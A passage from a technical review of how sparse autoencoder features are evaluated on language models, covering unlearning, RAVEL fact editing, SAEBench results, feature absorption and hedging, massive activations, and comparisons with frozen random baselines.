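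Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can remove the clamp and recover the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that clamping may still be useful when people can reach the model only through a company's servers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that even when a method does change the weights, tests of the model's output cannot distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge the model still has but does not express. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic about clamping, as its title shows.

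Side effects also appear when researchers strengthen features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to make a model safer by amplifying the features involved in refusing harmful requests. The model became harder to trick into complying, even over several turns of conversation, but it did worse on a range of benchmarks, including harmless inputs.

### RAVEL: changing one fact about Paris

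Unlearning tasks target a whole subject, so a crude edit can do fairly well. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests edits to a single fact. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and lists several attributes for each. For a city, these are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher has found features that seem to stand for a city's country. The test then goes as follows:

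1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the values of these features at the token "Tokyo".
2. Run it on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in, and replace the features' values at "Paris" with the recorded ones. The model should now answer "Japan".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

Step 2 tests whether the features carry the country, and step 3 tests whether they carry anything else. For a set of features $F$ and a target attribute $A$, such as country, the scores are

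$$\text{Cause} = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ changes to the other entity's value})$$

$$\text{Isolation} = \underset{B \neq A}{\text{mean}}\; P(\text{answer about } B \text{ stays the same})$$

$$\text{Disentanglement} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

where $B$ runs over the other attributes. If the country changes as intended in 70% of cases and the other attributes survive in 80%, the disentanglement score is 0.75.

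On questions that the model answers correctly, an edit with no effect still scores 0.5, the average of a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score about 0.5, with a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0.

Karvonen and colleagues estimated a realistic ceiling with a supervised method based on distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses examples of the desired answers to learn a rotation of the activation into new coordinates, a few of which hold the target attribute. Combined with a trained mask, it scored 0.87 in SAEBench. The useful range of the score is therefore about 0.5 to 0.87, and an autoencoder at 0.70 would be roughly halfway. The ceiling is only the best result of one method, which was trained for ten passes through the data, compared with two for the masks on autoencoder features.

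The model itself may partly explain the gap between 0.87 and 1. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tried had difficulty separating country from language, so the Paris example is among the hardest in the benchmark. The scoring of related facts is also odd, because a model that really placed Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia, but that consistent answer would lower the isolation score.

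In the original experiments, on Llama-2-7B, the autoencoder did poorly. The table gives disentanglement scores for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | Uses examples of the desired answers | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | No | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | No | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Autoencoder features | No | 48.6% | 46.8% |
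| Neurons chosen by a trained mask | Yes | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Yes | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other attributes | Yes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

On questions that the model answers correctly, the autoencoder scored no better than an edit with no effect would. Replacing the whole activation scored even lower, presumably because some answers then matched neither city. But the comparison is uneven, because the methods lower in the table learned directly from the desired answers, while a linear classifier chose the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder was also small by later standards, with 16,384 features, and it was trained on Wikipedia sentences about the entities.

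### Neurons and features in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, avoided the first of these problems by training the same kind of mask for every method. They tested four public autoencoders on two attributes of cities, country and continent. The neurons in this comparison are the coordinates of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has learned little geography, so they used only 40 cities, each with a one-token name, and put five worked examples in every prompt.

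The first two columns of numbers give the disentanglement score for changing the country and keeping the continent. The last two give the model's accuracy on the cities when it receives the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction.

| Method | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Neurons | 71% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
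| OpenAI, TopK | 73% | 70% | 95% | 88% |
| Bloom, standard ReLU | 43% | 64% | 56% | 77% |
| Apollo, trained to preserve the model's output | 54% | 44% | 67% | 83% |
| Apollo, trained to preserve output and later layers | 59% | 44% | 1% | 84% |

Neurons beat three of the four autoencoders and roughly tied with OpenAI's. Some of the low scores come from poor reconstruction, because if the reconstruction loses information about where the cities are, the model can't answer correctly with or without an edit. But poor reconstruction doesn't explain all of the low scores. At layer 5, the two Apollo autoencoders preserved more of the model's knowledge than Bloom's but scored 20 points lower.

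The neurons' score is also less impressive than it looks. At layer 1, the mask for changing the country replaced 89% of the neurons. The country then changed as intended in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. Replacing nearly all the neurons can score well because many pairs of cities share a continent. If 40% of the pairs did, replacing the entire activation would change every country, preserve 40% of the continents and score 70%. The pattern is the same for OpenAI's autoencoder, whose mask replaced about 70% of the active features. The country changed as intended in 95% of cases, and the continent stayed the same in 51%.

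So neither method separated the two facts well. They can be separated, since DAS found directions that changed the country and almost always left the continent unchanged. An autoencoder whose features aligned with those directions could have done as well. However, the study is small, and its training and test pairs use the same 40 cities. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues adopted the study's method of choosing features and applied it to a larger model and more attributes.

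### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The best-known success for feature edits involves Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find errors. Benchify needed tests without regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, but the model kept including them. The company had already tried improving its prompts and having a second model rewrite the answers.

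Adam Karvonen and three co-authors solved the problem with autoencoder features in December 2024. Their autoencoders, released as Tilde Research's *sieve coding*, read layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team trained them on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. While the model writes, the program computes a few chosen features. If they indicate a regular expression, the program shifts the activation along the features' directions to suppress the expression. The team also tried detection and steering with directions from supervised probes, using datasets it had assembled, and the features did better.

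Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, writes in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the result, if it holds, is the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that came from outside research. Marks gives two reasons for the success. It was hard to collect examples that differed only in the use of regular expressions, so the probes had poor training data. The features also had fewer side effects than prompting. Benchify's instructions were long and complicated, and each change to the prompt that discouraged regular expressions made the model break some other instruction.

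He was not sure how far either reason would apply to other tasks. He thought collecting the data was tricky and annoying but not fundamentally difficult, and that there was about a 30% chance the team had been unlucky with its probes. Larger models may also follow long instructions well enough to make the edit unnecessary. Even with today's models, prompting is often the stronger method. For example, dlouapre used features to make a Llama model talk about the Eiffel Tower and found that prompting still worked better.

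Another reader proposed a simpler solution. Benchify could discard any test that contains a regular expression, which a program can easily detect, and generate another. If one test in ten contained a regular expression, this would take 1.11 attempts per test on average. Marks thought the model might use regular expressions too often for this to be practical, but he urged the team to try it. This works only for behaviour that a program can recognise in the text, so the case for using features would be stronger on a task without such a check.

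Kantamneni and colleagues call the result promising but point out that it comes from a single case study. The study covers one habit of one model, and its comparison left out the strongest simple alternative. It does show that features can help when good labels are scarce.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies provide further examples of feature edits that work, including in image models, but they have not clearly tipped the balance against simpler methods. The most direct comparison ended in a tie. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained autoencoders on two image classifiers and used the features to edit the classifiers' weights permanently. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation coordinate $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the chosen feature's direction, then suppressing the feature changes the weight to

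$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$ and $c_j = 0.6$, the weight shrinks to 40% of its value. Suppressing the main feature for churches lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. With 100 classes, where more features are shared, the side effects were larger.

Flovik also tried two other methods. One was ROME, a method for editing facts in language models that he adapted to images. The other was steering with the same autoencoder features while the classifier runs. Both lowered accuracy on the target class to nearly zero, again with few side effects. The task may be too easy to show which method is better, since simply blocking the answer "church" would also stop a classifier from giving it. The features were more useful for understanding the classifier. Suppressing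 a feature for towers lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are shaped like columns, but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which the classifier can also recognise by other signs.

In image generators, removing one concept can damage another if the same features represent both. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by training the autoencoder to keep concepts apart, and measures how many of the features chosen for one object are also chosen for another. The full method removed objects better than versions with parts left out, which supports the idea that separating concepts helps.

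Zero ablation can also change a language model's behaviour, although it failed in the unlearning study. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines features that seem to help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Zeroing these features together at the last token, with the error term kept, lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and model. The controls were 20 random sets of the same size, with features that fire about as often and as strongly. This rules out that removing any equally active features would have done the same damage. Testing whether the autoencoder was needed would also require ablating directions found by a supervised method.

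## Why better reconstruction does not always improve downstream results

Researchers usually judge new autoencoder designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and they expect the more accurate designs to be better at detecting and removing concepts. SAEBench can be used to check this directly, because Karvonen and colleagues scored the same autoencoders on both reconstruction and downstream tasks.

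### Results from SAEBench

The main results cover autoencoders with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 below 100, the designs differ clearly in loss recovered. BatchTopK does best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU.

The architectures ranked differently on downstream tasks than on reconstruction. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. P-anneal autoencoders consistently had less absorption than Gated ones, although they recovered less of the language model's loss.

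Matryoshka's lead often disappears above an L0 of 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M at all. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographic traits too weakly for the test to work. The best evidence for the design therefore comes from one layer of one model.

Changing the width or the L0 also moves the metrics in different directions:

| Metric | Greater width | Higher L0 |
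|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka | Best at moderate values |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better, even above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Sometimes best at moderate values |

Scores on RAVEL, like those on TPP, are best at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. No single L0 suits every task, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. The effects of width on loss recovered, interpretability, absorption and SCR also hold in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have up to a million features.

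It is unclear whether disentanglement improves with width in ReLU autoencoders, as it does in Matryoshka ones. The SAEBench paper describes Matryoshka in its text as the only design that improves, but in a graph caption it lists both ReLU and Matryoshka as improving in SCR from 16,000 to 65,000 features. ReLU started with the lowest SCR scores of any design, so it had more room to improve.

### Newer designs and more interpretable features

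Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer autoencoder designs produce better features for classification. They compared eight designs, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to Matryoshka in December 2024, counting an updated ReLU recipe as a separate design. They used SAEBench autoencoders with 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. For each autoencoder, they trained probes on 16 features and averaged the test AUC over their 113 datasets. They then took each design's best average across L0 values.

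Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual designs. With eight data points, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the newer designs had clearly improved reconstruction at low L0, and probing did not improve comparably.

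Interpretability scores are also a weak guide to steering. In their ICLR paper *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders with 16,000 features each, across three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They scored each one for interpretability with SAEBench's automated method and for steering with AxBench, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

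The measure was Kendall's rank correlation. It goes through all pairs of autoencoders and counts the pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better ($C$) and those in which it steers worse ($D$). Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one therefore steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

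The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at L0 values of 160 and 320, and to −0.22 at 520, although with 15 autoencoders per level, only the correlation at 50 was clearly different from zero. When Wang and colleagues steered only with features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved greatly but the correlation fell to about zero.

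Arad and colleagues found that few features are good at both detecting a concept and steering towards it, which is consistent with a weak relationship. The relationship may also be stronger than Wang and colleagues measured, because they scored each autoencoder on 100 concepts drawn from its own features, so some autoencoders may have had easier concepts than others.

### Absorption

Some of the mismatch between reconstruction and usefulness comes from the training loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that an autoencoder can lower its loss by learning a general feature that does not activate on some of the examples it should detect.

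Take the general concept "starts with S" and the specific word "short". Let the model represent the letter by a direction $g$ and everything else about "short" by a direction $s$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "snake" is then $g$ (ignoring its other properties), and the activation on "short" is $g + s$. Two autoencoders could reconstruct these activations as follows:

| | One concept per feature | With absorption |
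|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S feature | $g$ | $g$ |
| Direction of the "short" feature | $s$ | $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active on "snake" | S feature, at 1 | S feature, at 1 |
| Active on "short" | Both features, at 1 each | "Short" feature only, at $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Reconstruction of "short" | $g + s$ | $g + s$ |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both autoencoders reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the one with absorption uses one active feature on "short" instead of two and has a smaller sparsity penalty. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the S feature's encoder weights are $g - s$, its value is 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short", where the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

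A TopK autoencoder activates a fixed number of features, so absorption frees a place for another feature that reduces the error. Absorption can therefore improve fidelity at a given L0.

The S feature becomes a worse detector because it now misses "short", and it misses more words as more of them get their own features. Ablation also becomes less precise. Zeroing the S feature leaves the first letter of "short" fully readable, and zeroing the "short" feature removes the word's other properties along with the letter.

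Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from four true features. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one true feature, active on 5% of inputs, fire only when another, active on 25%, also fired. The autoencoder's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs on which it should have fired.

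The same pattern appears in a Gemma Scope autoencoder on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity to a dense probe for the letter S, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the letter's direction as feature 6510 would.

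To check whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one at a time. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer, but this effect was no longer significant after they removed the probe's direction from the feature. The model was therefore using the letter information in this feature.

SAEBench scores absorption on first letters. Let $p$ be the direction of a dense probe for the letter, $M$ the set of main features for it, and $B$ the set of other features that contribute to the same direction. On a word where the main features supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains, the score is

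$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{j \in B} z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)}{\sum_{j \in B} z_j\,(d_j \cdot p) + \sum_{j \in M} z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)}$$

If the main features contribute 2 and the others 6, absorption is 0.75. For "short", it is 1. Other words that the probe classifies correctly score 0, and SAEBench averages the scores of all correctly classified words. By default, any active feature whose direction overlaps positively with the probe's counts towards $B$, so some of the score may come from chance overlaps.

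Absorption helps explain the effects of width and L0. A wide autoencoder has more features for single words, so more of them can take over part of a general feature's role. A higher L0 allows more features to be active at once, so leaving out the general feature brings less benefit. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features had high precision but low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested and concluded that adjusting the width or L0 is not enough to remove it.

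It also explains why Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations less well but do better on these tasks. Suppose the S feature belongs to the small inner group, which must reconstruct every activation by itself, and the "short" feature belongs only to the full set. The inner group's squared error on "short" is 2 if the S feature stays off and 1 if it fires, so training pushes the S feature to fire on all its cases. But the full autoencoder then uses two features on "short", which leaves one fewer to reconstruct the rest of the activation.

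### Splitting under a fixed ablation budget

In feature splitting, a feature for mathematics in a narrow autoencoder might become separate features for algebra and geometry in a wider one. Each new feature can fit its cases more closely, which improves reconstruction, and more specific features may be easier to describe. One Gemma Scope autoencoder has separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". A probe that uses both features detects the letter much better than a probe that uses only one.

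Unlike absorption, such a split doesn't have to leave gaps, and Chanin and colleagues do not regard it as a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when a test allows a fixed number of features. Suppose 20 features in a narrow autoencoder represent gender, and each splits into four equally important features in an autoencoder four times as wide. Ablating 20 features removes all the gender information from the narrow autoencoder but only about a quarter from the wide one. The wide autoencoder would therefore have a lower SCR even if it had separated gender from profession perfectly.

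Ablating more features did not stop SCR from falling with width for most designs, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption make wide autoencoders isolate concepts poorly. But each comparison ablated the same number of features at both widths, which does not fully correct for splitting. A fairer comparison would ablate 5 features at a width of 16,000 and 20 at 65,000, the same share of each autoencoder. SAEBench includes both settings, so its existing results are enough for this comparison.

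### Hedging between correlated features

Narrow autoencoders avoid some splitting and absorption, but they can have too few features to represent every true feature separately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how such an autoencoder can reduce its error by mixing two true features that tend to occur together into one learned feature.

They consider an autoencoder with a single learned feature. The inputs contain two true features, a general one, $g$, and a specific one, $s$. Only $g$ is active on 30% of inputs, both are active on 10%, and neither is active on the rest. Each has strength 1 when active, and their directions are at right angles. A learned feature that points along $g$ reconstructs every input perfectly except those with both features, where its squared error is 1, so its average squared error is 0.10.

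Now let the feature point at an angle $\theta$ from $g$ towards $s$, with the same direction in the encoder and decoder. The average error becomes

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - 2\sin\theta\cos\theta)$$

The error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.070 and the direction is $0.96g + 0.29s$. L0 is unchanged because the feature fires on the same inputs. The mixed feature therefore has a better sparsity-fidelity score than the pure one.

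Zeroing the mixed feature to ablate $g$ also changes $s$, which the researcher did not intend. When both true features are active, the mixed feature fires at 1.25, so the ablation subtracts about $1.19g + 0.36s$. That removes slightly too much of $g$ and more than a third of $s$. When only $g$ is active, the ablation leaves a negative amount of $s$, which never occurs in the original activations.

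Features that tend to exclude each other also mix, but with a negative sign. Stronger sparsity penalties can prevent hedging if two features are only loosely correlated, because a mixed feature would fire more often than one that tracks a single feature. They do not help if one feature is more specific and never occurs without the general one.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 new features, and continued training. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature should shift along the new feature's direction. They compared these shifts with those in a copy trained for just as long without the new features, and subtracted the overlap expected from random directions. Hedging declined with width and was far more severe at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest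 they tried.

Making an autoencoder wider therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same trade-off. Their inner groups are in effect narrow autoencoders, so they have less absorption but more hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each group counts in the loss, but both problems remained.

### Concept information lost in the error term

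An autoencoder can also leave out the particular information that a task requires. Squared error records how much of the activation is missing but not which part. Suppose the activations on two texts are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, where each coordinate represents a different concept. Two autoencoders reconstruct them as follows:

| | First text | Second text | Total squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
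| Original | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 2)$ | | |
| Autoencoder A | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 2)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Autoencoder B | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |

A detector that requires a coordinate to exceed 1.5 would miss the first concept in A's reconstructions and the second in B's, even though A and B have identical intrinsic scores. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such pairs exist at every level of its distortion measure. The proof shows that error and L0 do not determine which concepts a reconstruction preserves, but it does not show how often trained autoencoders differ in this way.

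The risk is greatest for concepts that account for little of the activation's variance. If a concept accounts for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers explained variance by only 0.001. A dense probe may still detect it easily in the original activation, because a classifier can give a large weight to a small signal. The loss of such signals may be why Google DeepMind's dense probes did worse on reconstructions than on the original activations when harmful prompts came from unfamiliar sources.

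### Massive activations

In some models, a few coordinates take extremely large values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations can make explained variance nearly useless as a measure of fidelity. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component.

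Let $w$ be that component's share of the variance, and let $u$ be the share of variance an autoencoder leaves unexplained. The total is a weighted average:

$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_{\text{component}} + (1 - w)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $u_{\text{rest}} \approx u_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained, and most concepts would have to be in the variance outside that component.

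Rankings of features by ablation effect also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage had no close match in an autoencoder trained from another starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. TopK training does not penalize large feature values, so each run can build the dominant component from a different combination of features. Adding a small penalty on those values raised the share of matched features in the top 50 from 6% to 95%. L0 and the error outside the component changed by less than 1%, so intrinsic scores would hardly distinguish the two versions.

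Delisle and Tan corrected the problem by removing the component before training and adding it back to the output. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. They also trained probes on 20 features for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, so the better reconstruction barely helped detection.

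Interventions did improve in some models. Each intervention changed the features that carry a sentence's grammatical number to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". The success rate with features from the top 50 rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The same distortion may explain a puzzling result that Delisle and Tan cite. Saraswatula and Klindt found in 2025 that whitening, which rescales activations so that all directions have similar variance, improved sparse probing but made reconstruction worse. When Delisle and Tan tried whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B, total error, which is determined mostly by the dominant component, rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but error outside that component fell by 39%.

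Massive activations probably explain little of the SAEBench pattern, because SAEBench's main fidelity score is loss recovered, which does not weight directions by their variance. Massive activations also affect Gemma-2 models less than most other models. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the massive-activation component is only a few per cent higher than the total unexplained share.

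### Good reconstruction without the true features

Each of these explanations holds only if the learned features differ from the model's true features. Nobody can list a language model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time. To make the task as easy as possible, they gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20.

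In the more realistic of two settings, some true features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on fewer than one in 100,000. The figures in the revised version of the paper are:

| Design | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

The autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features. Reconstruction can still be fairly good because, by the formula used to generate the data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings. An autoencoder can explain much of the variance with those alone and approximate the rest with mixtures. A rare concept, such as a particular kind of dangerous request, might have no feature of its own.

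In the other setting, every true feature was active equally often, on 0.6% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

This ranking contradicts SAEBench's, where Matryoshka beats TopK on most downstream metrics. One likely reason is that the artificial features fire independently of each other. None is a more specific case of another, so there is no absorption for Matryoshka to prevent. The experiment is good evidence that an autoencoder can have high explained variance without finding the true features, but weak evidence about which design to use on a language model.

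### Where the scores rise together

Large differences in reconstruction do tend to come with large differences in downstream performance. An autoencoder that has barely begun to train is poor at both. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU autoencoders with 16,000 features at six points in training, from the untrained state to 500 million tokens. Many metrics, both intrinsic and downstream, reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards.

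Reconstruction and downstream results also agree when ReLU is compared with later designs. ReLU had the worst loss recovered, and every other design beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Among the later designs, however, fidelity was a poor guide to the order. Raising L0 also improves reconstruction together with absorption, RAVEL and TPP, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it helps probing, but it often makes features harder for people to interpret.

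In Chanin's 2026 audit, SCR and TPP with 500 ablated features fell as training went on, so the agreement during training has exceptions. The audit also found that the average rank correlation between the benchmark's metrics was 0.44 among four autoencoders that differed in design and sparsity, but only 0.08 among four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in the number of nested groups. The exact values are uncertain with so few autoencoders, but the difference is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

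Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants three times from different random starting points. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of the probing test with 113 datasets. A researcher making small changes to a design will therefore get a clear signal from reconstruction and mostly noise from the downstream tasks, and may be tempted to keep improving reconstruction.

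## Checking that a downstream score reflects what the autoencoder learned

A good score on held-out texts shows that a feature detects a concept, but it doesn't show that training the autoencoder produced the match. Among tens of thousands of features, some will point partly towards almost any given concept even if their directions are random. Testing on held-out texts filters out features that fit the training labels by accident, but a random direction that overlaps with the concept will still score well.

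An invented example gives a sense of how large this effect can be. Suppose the activations on texts with and without a concept differ by 10 standard deviations along the concept's direction and vary by one standard deviation in every direction. A random direction with a cosine similarity of $c$ to the concept's direction then separates the two groups by $10c$ standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between them has an accuracy of

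$$\Phi(5c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a typical random direction has a $c$ of about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 0.021$, which gives an accuracy of 54%. The best of 65,000 random directions has a $c$ of about 0.093, which gives 68%, and the best of a million gives 70%. An accuracy of 68% would therefore be no evidence of learning. To find the corresponding figure for a real test, researchers need a baseline with as many features as the autoencoder but with less learning in it.

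### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines. Each is an ordinary autoencoder in which one part stays at or near its random starting values during training:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust when each feature fires and how strongly.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move a little. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point has fallen below 0.8 goes back to that limit.
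- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, so each feature responds to a random projection of the activation. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The frozen decoder uses random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, because these gave better reconstructions than directions drawn evenly from all directions. Matching the covariance gives this baseline some information about the language model.

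They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens of web text. The table shows the results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160. Fact editing is the RAVEL score, and the ranges are standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
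| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

No single baseline in the paper matches the fully trained autoencoders on all three measures. The abstract says that the baselines match them in sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), but these figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing, close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but is worse at probing.

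The interpretability comparison uses the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.88 in the body of the paper. The test covers 200 features per autoencoder and 100 passages per feature. Half of the passages activate the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The comparison is based on a single training run. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The gaps are larger in some other settings. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a probe on five features was wrong on 10% of texts with the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder and on 17% with the best frozen version. Fact editing shows almost no gap on that layer, but the fully trained autoencoder scores only 0.51 there and 0.53 on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Near-equal scores at this level show that the test failed to measure anything at these layers, so they are not evidence that random features edit facts as well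 as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three sets of activations, two designs and five frozen variants. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and in about two thirds of those for editing. Three seeds are too few to treat the non-significant differences as ties. In the main probing result, the trained autoencoder scored 0.721 and the baseline 0.692, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 in the baseline's favour to about 0.08 in the trained autoencoder's.

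The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's abstract suggests. Training usually improves the scores, but a large part of each score doesn't depend on training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A single-feature accuracy of 0.70 on these tasks is hard to interpret without the comparison to a frozen decoder, which gets 0.69.

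### Whether a soft-frozen decoder is random

An obvious objection is that a soft-frozen decoder still learns. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any of its directions being able to reach a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a feature doesn't need to match a concept's direction exactly in order to be useful. A direction $d$ at the limit of its allowed range has the form

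$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is its random starting point and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, so it can give the feature a similarity of about 0.6 to any concept's direction. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.09.

Explained variance shows how much the soft-frozen decoder learns. It is 0.430 when random directions drawn in the same way are held completely fixed, and 0.785 when the directions can move within their limits. This increase closes 84% of the gap to the fully trained autoencoder's 0.852.

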